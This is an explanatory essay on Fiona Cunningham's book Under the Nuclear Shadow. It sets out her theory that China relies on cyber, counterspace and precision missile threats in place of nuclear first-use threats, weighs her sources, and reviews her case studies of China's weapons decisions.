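# Fiona Cunningham's Under the Nuclear Shadow: China's Information-Age Weapons and Coercion Without Nuclear Threats

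## The problem the book addresses and the sources it uses

In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham examines how China approaches what she calls the limited war dilemma, which a nuclear-armed state faces when it wants to use force to coerce another nuclear-armed state without setting off a nuclear war. The opponent that matters most to Chinese planners is the United States.

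China prepares above all for a war over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan but might well do so. If American ships and aircraft joined the fighting, China's leaders would want Washington to pull back. In the 1990s, when they first had to plan for this, they could not expect to beat American forces with conventional (non-nuclear) weapons. They could threaten a nuclear strike, but Washington might not believe them because the United States could answer in kind. If they did nothing, they would have to make humiliating concessions or fight a war they would probably lose. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham describes the choice as one between abandoning a long-standing nuclear pledge and losing a conventional war.

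In Cunningham's terms, China lacked coercive leverage, the ability to change an adversary's decisions by inflicting or threatening harm. A missile that craters a runway grounds aircraft for a while, but it also gives leverage if a president concludes from the strike that worse will follow and that Taiwan is not worth it. In a January 2025 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she distinguished such "strategic" effects on decision-makers from tactical effects on the battlefield. A country can also use leverage before any shot is fired, in peacetime or in a crisis.

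Nuclear first use means using nuclear weapons before the adversary does. A state with a first-use posture equips and trains its forces to make this threat believable, for instance to halt a conventional war that is going badly. China adopted a no-first-use policy in 1964, when the statement accompanying its first nuclear test promised that it would use nuclear weapons only if another country attacked it with them first. Forces suited to such a policy need only survive an attack in sufficient numbers to strike back, which strategists call assured retaliation.

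Cunningham gave several reasons for China's no-first-use pledge on the podcast ChinaTalk in March 2025. It set China apart from the two superpowers and perhaps made its small arsenal look less threatening to them. China was also large enough to exhaust an invader without nuclear weapons. The pledge came from Mao Zedong, and military leaders have no power to change it. Michael Horowitz, the episode's co-host and a University of Pennsylvania professor who served in the Defense Department under President Biden, accepted that the pledge binds the generals. He doubted that it would bind the civilians above them, particularly if Xi Jinping thought the regime's survival was at stake. Cunningham answered that a missile force that has planned for years around retaliation has few first-use operations ready. Leaders could still order a first strike, but the crews would be acting outside their protocols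 and training. If she is right, a sudden reversal would be difficult, though a desperate leadership might still try one.

### The two usual answers

Cunningham argues that most nuclear-armed states have dealt with the limited war dilemma in one of two ways. The first, used by Pakistan and Russia, is to threaten nuclear first use. They in effect warn an opponent that a conventional war could turn nuclear, without specifying what would trigger that escalation. Russia has done this openly during its war in Ukraine, and ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, observed that two American presidents in a row have taken the threats seriously. Their credibility is weak against an opponent that can retaliate, because the opponent knows that carrying them out would invite the threatening state's own destruction.

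The other answer is to build conventional forces strong enough for a decisive victory. Cunningham's main example is the United States after the Cold War, whose precision bombing in the 1991 Gulf War showed China's officers how far behind they were. She points out that being able to fight a superior enemy to a stalemate is not enough, because a state would still need some way of escalating to win. When one side can clearly win, both sides know the result in advance, and the weaker one has reason to stay out. Such forces take decades to build. In the early 2000s, Chinese leaders were thinking of milestones in 2020 and 2030, and of matching the world's best militaries by about 2050 if the economy allowed.

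Cunningham sees China as taking a third course, which she calls strategic substitution. China threatens to escalate with what she calls "information-age weapons", which are offensive cyber operations, counterspace capabilities (means of attacking satellites or their links to Earth) and precision conventional missiles. It keeps its nuclear weapons for retaliation. China did not visibly choose either of the other two courses, and many commentators suspected that its pledge concealed a posture like Pakistan's or Russia's.

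### The author and the book

The book opens with a 2007 test in which China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites with a missile. Cunningham, an Australian who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, was in college at the time and remembers seeing the story on the front page of the *Sydney Morning Herald* and wondering what it meant.

Cunningham developed most of the book's argument in her doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under M. Taylor Fravel, a specialist in Chinese military strategy. Her dissertation, *Maximizing leverage* (2018), already used the phrase "strategic substitution" and examined seven Chinese decisions since 1988 about space, cyber and missile forces. It was more ambitious than the book in one respect, because it offered a theory of how states choose a force posture, meaning how they equip, organise and plan to use a weapon. In that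 theory, states estimate how much the adversary's retaliation would hurt them. The book only suggests factors that may push a state one way or another, and Cunningham told her UCLA audience that a proper theory would need to compare several countries. *Strategic Substitution* (2022), an article in the academic journal *International Security*, appeared between the dissertation and the book. It set out the theory and centred on China's turn to cyberattacks and similar weapons after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

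Princeton University Press published the book on 7 January 2025. It has since won two prizes for first books, both listed in Cunningham's biography at CISAC, the Stanford security centre where she was once a fellow. They are the Peter Katzenstein prize, for work in international relations, comparative politics or political economy, and the 2025 Edgar S. Furniss award, for an exceptional contribution to the understanding of security. In the Mershon Center's *Fiona Cunningham receives 2025 Edgar S. Furniss Book Award* (2026), the historian Geoffrey Parker, chair of the Furniss committee, calls the book "a sophisticated, highly original interpretation" of China's deterrence strategies.

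Peter Dombrowski (2025) reviewed the book for the *Naval War College Review*, and Elsa Kania (2025) reviewed it for the Arms Control Association in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*. Tong Zhao (2026) discussed it with two other recent books in *The Bomb is Back*, for the *China Books Review*.

### How an outsider can study the PLA

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party, not the state. They publish much less about their thinking than the American military does, but Cunningham explained to ChinaTalk why they publish anything.

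Militaries disclose some of their thinking because they have to teach their officers. Until at least about ten years ago, visitors to certain Chinese bookshops could buy published books on what the PLA was researching and teaching about almost every aspect of war. Militaries also disclose information to deter. A state deters by making an adversary afraid of what will follow, but an adversary won't fear a weapon it has never heard of, and will discount one that its owner seems to have no plan for using. A military that buys weapons in order to threaten with them must therefore reveal something about what they can do, when it would use them and how it has organised the units that hold them. Horowitz's more general rule is that states reveal capabilities to deter or coerce, and conceal them for actual conflict.

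The argument works better for some of China's weapons than for others. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan during the 1995–96 crisis so that everyone would notice. But Cunningham conceded in The Wire China's *Fiona Cunningham on How China Wields Its Weapons of War* (2025) that China does not officially acknowledge having offensive cyber or counterspace capabilities. To study those two, outsiders depend heavily on what Chinese officers have written for one another.

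A military also has reason to exaggerate when it discloses something to frighten an enemy. Texts for PLA classrooms are less suspect because the officers who study them may one day have to act on them, but enthusiasm can distort them too. Cunningham describes PLA authors around 2000 as writing "breathlessly" about what the new weapons would do to the United States.

Cunningham worked from hundreds of Chinese-language documents, many of which she gathered during more than a year of fieldwork in China, much of it before the pandemic. To study the decisions themselves, she used leaders' speeches, memoirs, biographies and chronologies, which are dated records of a leader's activities. One chronology covers Liu Huaqing, a former vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. A biography of Zhu Guangya, a nuclear scientist who became a leader of the defence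 industry, gave her a perspective from the weapons laboratories.

These records let her trace orders down the chain of command. After the Belgrade bombing, for example, she follows an instruction from Jiang Zemin, then China's top leader, through a vice-chairman of the commission to the small groups of officers who studied the options and sent recommendations back up. The dates matter because she argues that crises set off the search for new weapons, so a decision made before the crisis would count against her theory. Some decisions can be dated only roughly. For counterspace weapons, she can only infer from Jiang's speeches that the decision came between late 2000 and late 2002, which is after the bombing.

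PLA teaching and research texts describe how officers expected to use a weapon, against which targets and under whose authority, which helps Cunningham tell a weapon for coercion from one for ordinary fighting. Sometimes she also draws evidence from what the texts omit. In the early 2000s, Chinese strategists argued fiercely over whether to attach conditions to the no-first-use policy. Leaked teaching materials from the Second Artillery, as the PLA's missile force was then called, discuss lowering the nuclear threshold and sending nuclear signals to an enemy, but they contain no campaign of nuclear first use to follow if the enemy ignored those signals. Cunningham did find a missile officer's dissertation that explored what such a campaign might look like, including a nuclear detonation in space if a war over Taiwan went badly. The dissertation shows that an officer could think about the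 option, but it is much weaker evidence than official teaching material of what the force was preparing to do.

Interviews are the book's third most important source. Cunningham told The Wire China that she relied most heavily on documents, and that conversations with Chinese experts, some at institutions with PLA ties, helped her compare the strengths and weaknesses of the different weapons. She also put to them the idea that China uses information-age weapons to compensate for its conventional weakness and restrained nuclear strategy, and it "resonated". This is mild support at best, because people may agree with a visitor's theory out of politeness or because it flatters their country's restraint. The interviews are more useful for detecting changes in experts' views. Between 2014 and 2016, she noticed that some had begun to question whether launching nuclear missiles on warning of an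 attack, before anything had landed, would break China's no-first-use pledge.

Accounts differ on how many interviews Cunningham conducted. She said at UCLA that she had interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. Schneider, introducing her on ChinaTalk, said the book drew on over 200 interviews, and she neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Her own number is safer to use, although both could be true if she interviewed the same people several times over a decade of visits, which she has not said she did.

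### What the sources leave out

Cunningham accepts that researchers working from open sources will never learn China's actual war plans, the exact specifications of its weapons or the precise details of certain PLA organisations. She would particularly like to read the PLA's equivalent of American joint doctrine publications, because she could then check whether the debates she has studied match real planning. She thinks even the best intelligence could not reveal what was in leaders' minds when they made their choices, or what they would decide in a crisis over Taiwan.

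The decision records are also incomplete in a less obvious way, because officials do not write down reasons that everyone in the room takes for granted. Cunningham says the records alone would suggest that the PLA simply picked the best weapons for coercion once its leaders had ruled out nuclear first use and decisive conventional victory. She had to compare the chosen weapons with plausible ones that China passed over before she could see two unstated considerations: which technologies were available and how firmly the party could control them.

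One academic reviewer, who assesses the book from the perspectives of a theorist, a China watcher and a policymaker, admires the depth and breadth of the research and sees substantial value in it for policymakers, but finds that the sourcing naturally limits its policy implications. The criticism is fair, and much of it follows from the age of the evidence. An official in Washington wants to know what the PLA would do now, but Cunningham's records are fullest on the choices of the 1990s and early 2000s. She says that outsiders lack doctrinal evidence on China's no-first-use policy for the last two decades. On cyber forces, she can follow the PLA's internal discussions into the mid-2010s, and since the pandemic she has returned to China and collected some new PLA publications about the war in Ukraine.

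There is little evidence about more recent decisions. In 2024 China disbanded the Strategic Support Force, which had held its cyber and space units. A year later, Cunningham could find almost nothing about what had become of those units or why the leadership had disbanded the force. Cunningham also cannot confirm from the available sources whether Chinese leaders took the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as a sign that they needed more leverage. She considers the visit the most likely such moment since the war in Ukraine began.

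## The theory of strategic substitution

Strategic substitution combines an aggressive plan for some non-nuclear weapons with a restrained plan for nuclear ones. In Cunningham's words, this "dares an adversary to use nuclear weapons first".

Suppose American forces join a war over Taiwan and China responds by shutting down part of the US power grid. The president can back down, keep fighting despite the attacks, or use nuclear weapons first. Using them would put American cities at risk, because China has prepared its forces to retaliate. China's leaders had doubted that anyone would believe them if they threatened to start a nuclear war, and the grid attack would leave Washington with the same problem of making such a threat believable. Cunningham described this to The Wire China as "calling their bluff".

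The dare depends on China's capacity for assured retaliation. It also does little to stop an adversary from fighting on. Cunningham counts this among the approach's limits, since the adversary's conventional and nuclear forces can still respond.

China gives up explicit nuclear threats when it substitutes information-age weapons for them, but it still benefits from the adversary's fear of nuclear war, which is part of what makes these weapons frightening. At the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham said the approach raises the risk of escalation all the way up to the nuclear level. The word "substitution" can mislead readers about this risk. Synergy Journal's *Book Talk* (2026), a report on a talk Cunningham gave for the University of Toronto, describes the weapons as providing leverage "while escaping any nuclear escalation".

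Cunningham also allows for China using the same weapons in ordinary combat, so a missile bought mainly to coerce Washington could still be used to sink a ship. A state that chooses strategic substitution can also build up conventional or nuclear forces in the background, which might later let it adopt one of the usual answers. Kania objects that the three answers are "far from mutually exclusive" and that China now seems to be pursuing all of them. Cunningham's definition can accommodate this, because it concerns which forces China relies on for coercion. The drawback is that evidence of a new missile silo or a battlefield exercise is not enough on its own to refute her theory.

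### Which weapons qualify

The information-age weapons that Cunningham studies create "additional pathways for a limited conventional war to become a nuclear war". She uses three criteria to identify them, and not every weapon that depends on computer networks qualifies.

A suitable weapon must be hard to defend against and able to do large-scale damage to an adversary's society, armed forces or allies. A cyberattack that blacks out a city would qualify, but one that only steals data would not, because it leaves the victim's networks running.

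Using the weapon must also cross a threshold that both sides recognise. Countries at war often observe unspoken limits on how intensely they fight, where they fight and who takes part. No country has waged war in space, so a state that attacked satellites would break one of these limits, and its adversary might wonder whether it would break the nuclear limit too. Thresholds can weaken over time, though. Cunningham's host at the UCLA Burkle Center, Margaret Peters, suggested cyberattacks had become too routine to stand out. Cunningham largely agreed, but thought breaking into a network that controls nuclear weapons would still look very provocative.

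The remaining criterion is that the weapon shares technology with nuclear forces, so using it risks inadvertent nuclear escalation, a nuclear war that neither side intended. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Satellites and computer networks can also support both nuclear and conventional operations, so a country that loses a satellite in a conventional war may fear that a nuclear strike is coming. Strategists call such links entanglement. Cunningham told The Wire China that shared technology is perhaps the most important way these weapons threaten escalation.

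Cunningham acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether attacks with these weapons are more escalatory than ordinary conventional fighting. Her explanation of China's choices can hold either way, because it depends on whether Chinese decision-makers believed in the weapons' effects when they chose them, not on whether the weapons would work in a war.

*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, offers a rival account of non-nuclear coercion. It describes a "power-risk tradeoff", in which actions that put more pressure on the target also raise the risk of escalation. The article recommends a limited conventional option, aimed at something the enemy could bear to lose, that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect. In Cunningham's theory of strategic substitution, by contrast, weapons get much of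 their power from crossing thresholds and making the enemy worry about what will come next.

### From crisis to weapon

In Cunningham's account, the choice of these weapons begins with a leverage deficit, a gap between the coercive power a state has and the power it expects to need. A crisis exposes the gap, and leaders then look for more leverage before the next dispute. Without a leverage deficit, she argues, they continue their existing modernisation plans.

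China's leaders wanted leverage that they could acquire quickly and that the United States would find credible. This ruled out the usual options, because conventional superiority would take too long to achieve and threats to use nuclear weapons first would not be credible. China could develop information-age weapons sooner than it could correct the conventional balance, and threats to use them were easier to believe than nuclear threats because the weapons were less destructive. A state concerned only about speed or only about credibility could choose differently. For example, a conventionally weak state that was confident in its nuclear threats could adopt a first-use posture.

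The historical record could contradict this account at several points, starting with the dates of the decisions. Cunningham said at the UCLA Burkle Center that she begins each case study well before the decision, to check that China already had the necessary technology and had not yet acted on it. In ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow*, she gives the example of "computer virus weapons", which Chinese officers began studying around the time of the Gulf War but China did not actively pursue until after the Belgrade bombing eight years later.

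The theory also risks circular reasoning. Cunningham says that Jiang Zemin's reaction to the Belgrade bombing "defined that event as a leverage deficit". If a crisis counts as a leverage deficit only when leaders respond by seeking weapons, no crisis could disprove the theory. Testing it requires separate evidence that leaders thought their existing forces were inadequate.

In 2001, an American reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. Cunningham remembers the crisis as "enormous" and discusses it in the book, but at the UCLA Burkle Center she listed only the Taiwan Strait crisis and the Belgrade bombing as leverage deficits. The collision happened during the two-year period in which, by her estimate, Jiang decided on counterspace weapons, so the timing alone cannot show that the bombing, rather than the collision, prompted his decision.

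The theory also predicts that national leaders will start the search for leverage. If one branch of the PLA had pushed for a weapon to protect its budget, bureaucratic politics would explain the decision better. The missile force did lobby for conventional missiles before the crises, so Cunningham has to show that national leaders later wanted them for coercion. Her account of the leaders' priorities would fail if the records showed that they chose the substitutes even though they considered nuclear threats credible or expected conventional superiority soon.

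Finally, if the PLA had planned to use the weapons only to win battles, China would have been pursuing the conventional answer. To check for this, Cunningham compares each weapon with a shadow case, a similar weapon that China could have chosen for coercion but did not. She can then see how China behaves when it buys a weapon for ordinary fighting.

Horowitz doubts that particular crises mattered that much. He told ChinaTalk that without the Taiwan Strait crisis or the Hainan collision, "something else would have triggered similar developments", given China's rise and repeated displays of American military superiority. Cunningham replied that political crises create the urgent demand for ways to deter the United States. Without them, she thinks, China might have modernised its conventional forces without investing in non-nuclear strategic weapons. They are partly discussing different things,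 since Horowitz's argument applies best to conventional modernisation and he left open what else China would have built.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why a less destructive weapon can make a better threat. They are an illustration and do not come from the book. Suppose that a threat coerces an adversary when

damage × believed probability > stake

where the stake is what the adversary would lose by backing down, and the probability is the chance, in the adversary's eyes, that the other side would carry out the threat. Set the stake at 10.

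| Threat | Damage | Believed probability | Expected cost | Does it coerce? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nuclear strike | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | No |
| Cyberattack | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | Yes |
| Cyberattack against better defences | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | No |

The nuclear strike would do 25 times as much damage as the original cyberattack, but the adversary thinks it 100 times less likely. Better defences then make the cyber threat fail, even though the adversary finds it just as believable. With damage at 15, the threat would work again only if the adversary put its probability above two-thirds.

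The main thing missing is the added risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a cyberattack, once launched, has a probability *q* of leading to a nuclear war in which the adversary loses a further 1,000. Even with the better defences, the adversary's expected loss is then 0.5 × (15 + 1,000*q*). This exceeds 10, which restores the threat, when *q* is greater than 0.005, or half a per cent.

But China would suffer in that war too, and an adversary who knows this may doubt that China would launch the cyberattack at all. The risk of escalation also has opposing effects in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article with a formal model of conventional wars that can turn nuclear by accident. The nuclear risk makes war worse for everyone, but a state may need to spend either more or less on conventional forces to deter an attack.

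The stake is not fixed either. Cunningham told The Wire China that Beijing might underestimate how much a war over Taiwan would matter to America's wider reputation. If the true stake were 25, even the original cyber threat would fail. Schneider raised the possibility on ChinaTalk that an attack could also make Americans more determined to fight, comparing a blackout in Texas with Pearl Harbor.

A single figure for damage also leaves out how unpredictable cyberattacks are. Cunningham thinks this unpredictability helps make the threat credible, because an attack might be "a total fizzle" but might also be very bad. A cautious president would pay more attention to the worst case than to the average.

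### Brinkmanship and calibrated escalation

A weapon gives little leverage until its owner has decided how to organise and use it. Cunningham distinguishes two ways to do this. A state with a brinkmanship posture organises its weapons so that using them quickly creates a risk of escalation that neither side fully controls. A calibrated escalation posture lets leaders raise the pressure step by step. Cunningham explained at the UCLA Burkle Center that the postures differ in four respects.

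| | Brinkmanship | Calibrated escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Weapons that can create a risk of escalation rapidly | More sophisticated weapons, with sensors that show what each strike has done |
| Doctrine | Provocative attacks early in the conflict | Limited attacks first, then more valuable targets |
| Delegation of authority | Low-level operators, or even private companies and vigilante hackers, may act | Top leaders keep tight control |
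| Signalling | Leaders leave the adversary guessing about capabilities and plans | Leaders make the next steps clear |

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated brinkmanship with two people near the edge of a cliff, where a puff of wind could send both over. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) trace the risk to accidents, leaders' limited control over themselves and their limited control over others. Delegation increases the risk from limited control over others. A hacker who acts without orders may take a crisis further than the leaders intended, and an adversary who knows this has reason to be careful.

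Cunningham suggests three influences on the choice of posture. Calibrated escalation requires advanced technology, such as satellites that can photograph a base after a strike. Political leaders who insist on controlling their armed forces, as the Chinese Communist Party does, will tend to prefer calibrated escalation. A state that is vulnerable to the same kind of attack will also tend to prefer it. China moved its cyber forces from brinkmanship to calibrated escalation between 2012 and 2014, as its dependence on computer networks grew.

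These influences do not amount to a full theory, because Cunningham gives no way to tell which will prevail. The party's wish for control, for example, should have favoured tight supervision of China's hackers from the start, but she told ChinaTalk that cyber operations were the only area in which lower-level commanders had some authority in practice. An analyst can therefore use her theory to predict which weapons a state will seek, but not how dangerously it will organise them.

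Kania asks whether Chinese leaders can get the strategic effects they want while delegating so little authority. The technology that these weapons share with nuclear forces makes them frightening, but it also makes escalation harder to calibrate. Even if leaders control exactly when a conventional missile is launched, the adversary may think it is carrying a nuclear warhead.

### Drones and artificial intelligence

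Armed drones resemble conventional missiles, but Cunningham argues that until recently they did not meet her criteria. They had shorter ranges than missiles, delivered firepower less efficiently and were easier to stop. China also uses some of its missiles to carry nuclear weapons, but it did not use drones that way.

The war in Ukraine has made drones a more plausible substitute. In Operation Spider's Web in 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with dozens of small, cheap drones. Drones are also harder to defend against when they can guide themselves in the last stage of flight or attack in swarms.

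Spider's Web exposes an ambiguity in the shared-technology criterion. Ukraine's drones hit nuclear-capable aircraft but did not carry nuclear weapons themselves. At the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham extended the criterion to weapons that can attack an adversary's nuclear forces or the systems supporting them. Drones meet that broader criterion, but so might almost any weapon accurate enough to hit a bomber on the ground. Distinguishing a substitute from an ordinary weapon would then depend mostly on the other two criteria.

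Cunningham predicts that even if drones meet the criteria for strategic substitution, the PLA will use them mainly to improve its conventional operations unless China faces a new leverage deficit. She thinks the PLA has concentrated on that use so far. Kania already sees more coercive use, citing unmanned systems in operations meant to pressure decision-makers in Taiwan and the United States. These operations count against Cunningham's prediction only if they threaten serious escalation, because flying a drone near Taiwan to harass it falls far short of a strike on bombers.

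Cunningham excludes artificial intelligence (AI) because it is a general-purpose technology, used across conventional, nuclear and information-age forces. But if AI gave the PLA a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, China might seek a decisive conventional victory and have less need for substitutes. Kania expects AI to also create new ways to gain coercive leverage. The two views are compatible, since AI could make a cyberattack more threatening without being a separate kind of weapon.

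### Does the theory apply outside China?

Many countries have information-age weapons. Cunningham told The Wire China that the United States uses them mainly to strengthen its conventional fighting and parts of its nuclear strategy. It already has good options in both areas, so it has less need for a substitute.

Russia comes closer, with precision missiles, cyber operations and a revived counterspace programme. Like China, it worried about whether its nuclear threats were credible, but it kept a first-use posture. At the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham described Russia's non-nuclear weapons as steps on an escalation ladder that make its nuclear use more believable. China uses similar weapons to leave any first use of nuclear weapons to its opponent.

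India's nuclear policy is the most similar to China's. India plans for assured retaliation and has a no-first-use pledge, though with more conditions than China's. Cunningham thinks India might move towards strategic substitution, but does not count it as a case yet.

Iran and Japan only partly fit the theory. When Cunningham discussed them in January 2025, Iran had invested heavily in missiles and cyber operations, while sanctions and the threat of military action made it difficult to build a nuclear weapon. But without nuclear weapons, Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation while daring a nuclear-armed opponent to strike first.

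Japan relies on the United States for nuclear protection and has been acquiring missiles that could reach the Chinese mainland. Using them could provoke Chinese nuclear threats and draw the United States into the war, which gives Tokyo some leverage over both countries. Kania thinks more American allies may want such weapons as they come to doubt Washington's guarantees.

Cunningham said one of the questions she struggled with most was whether she was studying "a China phenomenon" or something more general. After examining many other countries, she concluded that only China has the full combination of capabilities, preferences and decisions. She argues for a wider theory because its parts are common. Many states doubt that nuclear threats will work, and many cannot build conventional forces fast enough. She also wants theories that can explain China's behaviour instead of treating it as an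 outlier.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory's parts, but the full combination has been little tested outside China. Cunningham can check whether the same reasoning recurs across several Chinese decisions about different weapons. But those decisions cannot show that another government in the same position would choose as China did, because they all came from one political system with one main adversary.

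Whether China keeps relying on substitutes depends partly on why its leaders doubted nuclear threats. Zhao argues that China's nuclear restraint came less from special wisdom than from material constraints, and quotes Mao's remark about "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". If Zhao is right, a richer China may lose its reason for using substitutes. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, since Pakistan also faced a stronger conventional opponent and chose to threaten nuclear first use. Cunningham can explain the difference by what leaders believed about nuclear threats, but she then needs to explain where those beliefs came from.

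India would offer a useful test of Cunningham's theory. If a crisis convinced India's leaders that they lacked leverage over China, and they still doubted that nuclear threats would work, the theory implies that they would look for substitutes they could acquire quickly. If they instead weakened their no-first-use pledge or relied on a slow conventional build-up, the theory would look much more specific to China.

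## How China came to adopt missiles, cyber operations and counterspace weapons

Cunningham tests her theory on China's three decisions to adopt a substitute: conventional missiles in 1995, offensive cyber operations after 1999, and counterspace weapons soon afterwards. She starts each case study years before the decision so that she can test whether available technology alone could explain its timing, and she pairs each weapon with a shadow case.

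The shadow case for missiles is the bomber, which can also deliver conventional explosives to a distant airfield. At the end of 1995, the PLA finished a five-year plan with heavy investment in conventional missiles. Cunningham recounts in her CLM interview that in January 1996 Liu Huaqing of the Central Military Commission acknowledged how backward China's bombers were.

The comparison helps explain why China chose missiles over bombers to hit the same targets, but it is less useful for showing whether China wanted missiles for coercion. A shadow case is most useful when the rejected weapon was a viable choice, and by Liu's own account the bombers were not good enough to be one.

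### Missiles

In 1988 China's planners stopped preparing mainly for a superpower invasion and turned to "local wars" over disputed territory on China's borders. Taiwan was one of several possible conflicts, and planners could not be sure that the United States would join in. The change left the Second Artillery, which then had only nuclear weapons, without an obvious role. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that when leaders asked what it would do in a local war, the force proposed arming itself with conventional missiles. One missile base commander wrote of the "deep humiliation" that he and the force would feel if they could do nothing to help. The worry was realistic. Around the end of the Cold War, the leadership downgraded several missile bases because they had too few people or their weapons had too short a range.

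The government had told China's arms industry to earn its own revenue, so the industry developed short-range conventional missiles to sell in the Middle East. The sales fell through after the United States pressed China to cancel them, and the Second Artillery saw an opportunity to acquire the missiles. American efforts to keep the missiles out of the Middle East therefore helped create a force that now threatens American bases in another region.

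By 1995 China had some conventional missiles and a branch of the PLA that wanted more. Neither required a leverage deficit, which Cunningham uses to explain what happened next. That summer the United States gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit Cornell University. Beijing saw the visa as a step towards American support for Taiwanese independence and responded with missile launches near the island. China's military leaders judged afterwards that such launches were a good way to deter independence and keep the United States out. Cunningham said at the UCLA Burkle Center that China decided that December to build a larger, longer-range and more accurate missile force that could threaten both Taiwan and American forces in the region.

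Cunningham can document a series of leadership meetings from late 1995 onwards and the five-year plan, which gave prominence to missiles and other "assassin's mace" weapons (a Chinese term for trump cards). She infers the leaders' motive from the meetings. She told ChinaTalk that "we can surmise" that national leaders had come to recognize, as the Second Artillery had earlier, that missiles could intimidate an opponent whom China could not match in conventional fighting.

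Cunningham says the crisis confirmed to Chinese leaders that the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan, but the order of events complicates her account. China made its missile decision in December 1995, three months before the best-known American move of the crisis. In March 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan after China held a second round of exercises to influence Taiwan's presidential election. In December, Chinese leaders had much less to base their decision on: a visa, the political support it implied, and their own satisfaction with the missile launches.

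The later growth of the force is easier to connect to the carriers. Cunningham told The Wire China that the first feasibility studies for an anti-ship ballistic missile date to 1997, as does work on the technology for hitting moving targets. China greatly expanded its short-range force facing Taiwan in 1998 or 1999, and in 2003 it set up a unit to test its first medium-range conventional missile. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* also traces the decision to develop "carrier killer" missiles to the Taiwan Strait crisis. Most likely, the December plan was the first stage of the buildup, and the carriers gave China reasons to develop missiles that could reach further and hit ships.

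### Cyber operations

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Clinton apologised in public and wrote privately to Jiang Zemin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations*. Chinese leaders did not believe that such an advanced military could have bombed the embassy by mistake. Once Jiang took that view, it became the official position, and officials would have found it hard to revise even if they had seen contrary evidence. The war itself also worried Chinese leaders, because NATO was fighting without UN Security Council approval and they feared the United States might do the same in one of China's own disputes.

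Cunningham traces what followed through several levels of command. Jiang called a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group, and said he was "shocked and indignant" and that "the Chinese people cannot be bullied". He ordered the PLA to find ways to strengthen China's defences. Zhang Wannian, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, passed the order on. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, said the armed forces needed a way to "win from a position of inferiority". Small groups of officers then studied the Kosovo war, compared the options and made recommendations that eventually reached Jiang.

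Jiang began the search and approved the result, but Cunningham found that he had no strong views about which weapons to buy. Officials below him set the limits on that choice. Zhu Guangya, the nuclear scientist, doubted that threatening nuclear first use would work against an opponent that also had nuclear weapons. Zhang warned that China's conventional forces were weak and that money was short. Cunningham regards leaders at this level as the main architects of strategic substitution.

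Their warnings also help Cunningham avoid circular reasoning, because she does not have to infer from China's later purchases alone that senior people thought its forces inadequate. This evidence is imperfect, since generals seldom tell political leaders that they have enough. But Zhang's complaint about money suggested a need for something cheap rather than a general build-up.

Cyberattacks looked inexpensive to the PLA. Its officers had noticed Serbian militias defacing NATO web pages during the Kosovo War, crude attacks that showed how quickly a weaker side could cause trouble for a more advanced one. The PLA had also concluded that its planned missile force would not be enough to keep the United States out of a future war. Around this time, its officers commonly argued that "information deterrence", which included threats of cyberattack, would work well against a country that depended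 on computers far more than China did.

At first, almost nobody was in charge of China's cyber operations. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that the leadership let "a thousand flowers" bloom, and every important part of the PLA set up its own hacking operation, for spying as well as for attack. She classes the result as a brinkmanship posture because low-level operators had a good deal of freedom. It may not count as a posture, though, because her definition involves organising weapons to create a risk of escalation, and much of the risk here came from a failure to organise them.

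By about 2010 China's armed forces, economy and society also depended on computer networks, and its leaders could see other countries using cyber operations for military effect. An attack by an unsupervised Chinese unit might now provoke damaging retaliation for something the leaders had never approved. From 2012 the PLA held a long series of meetings to review its progress. One assessment was that it had made real gains in capability but that "everyone is fighting their own war". Another was that careless operations would harm the national interest, although the PLA still wanted to use cyber operations for leverage.

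In 2014 Xi Jinping pressed the PLA to reorganise and became chair of a new party group on internet security. A document published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the group as part of a substantial reorganisation. The group's remit was much wider than the armed forces, so it is evidence of Xi's general wish for control but reveals little about military hacking. In a 2015 white paper, the government acknowledged for the first time that China had cyber defences, though not that it had offensive forces. PLA strategists were more candid in a new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a leading PLA text. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* reported that the new edition explicitly acknowledged network warfare forces after years of official denials.

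American pressure is a competing explanation for the change. The Obama administration complained loudly about PLA hackers who stole companies' secrets, and in 2014 it indicted several PLA officers. Cunningham thinks the administration was "pushing on an open door", since the PLA's review had begun two years earlier. She also notes that large falls in PLA hacking, tracked by the security company FireEye, coincided with Central Military Commission meetings about military reform. She accepts that the two influences are hard to separate. The spying did not stop, because hackers outside the PLA took over some of the industrial espionage while the PLA concentrated on military work.

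Even under tighter control, China might attack just as early. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* describes a PLA that is increasingly aware of China's vulnerability but consistently prefers to strike first in cyber warfare. Leaders could act on both by ordering a small attack early and holding larger ones back. That would still count as calibrated escalation, but a large opening attack would not, even if Beijing had authorised it carefully.

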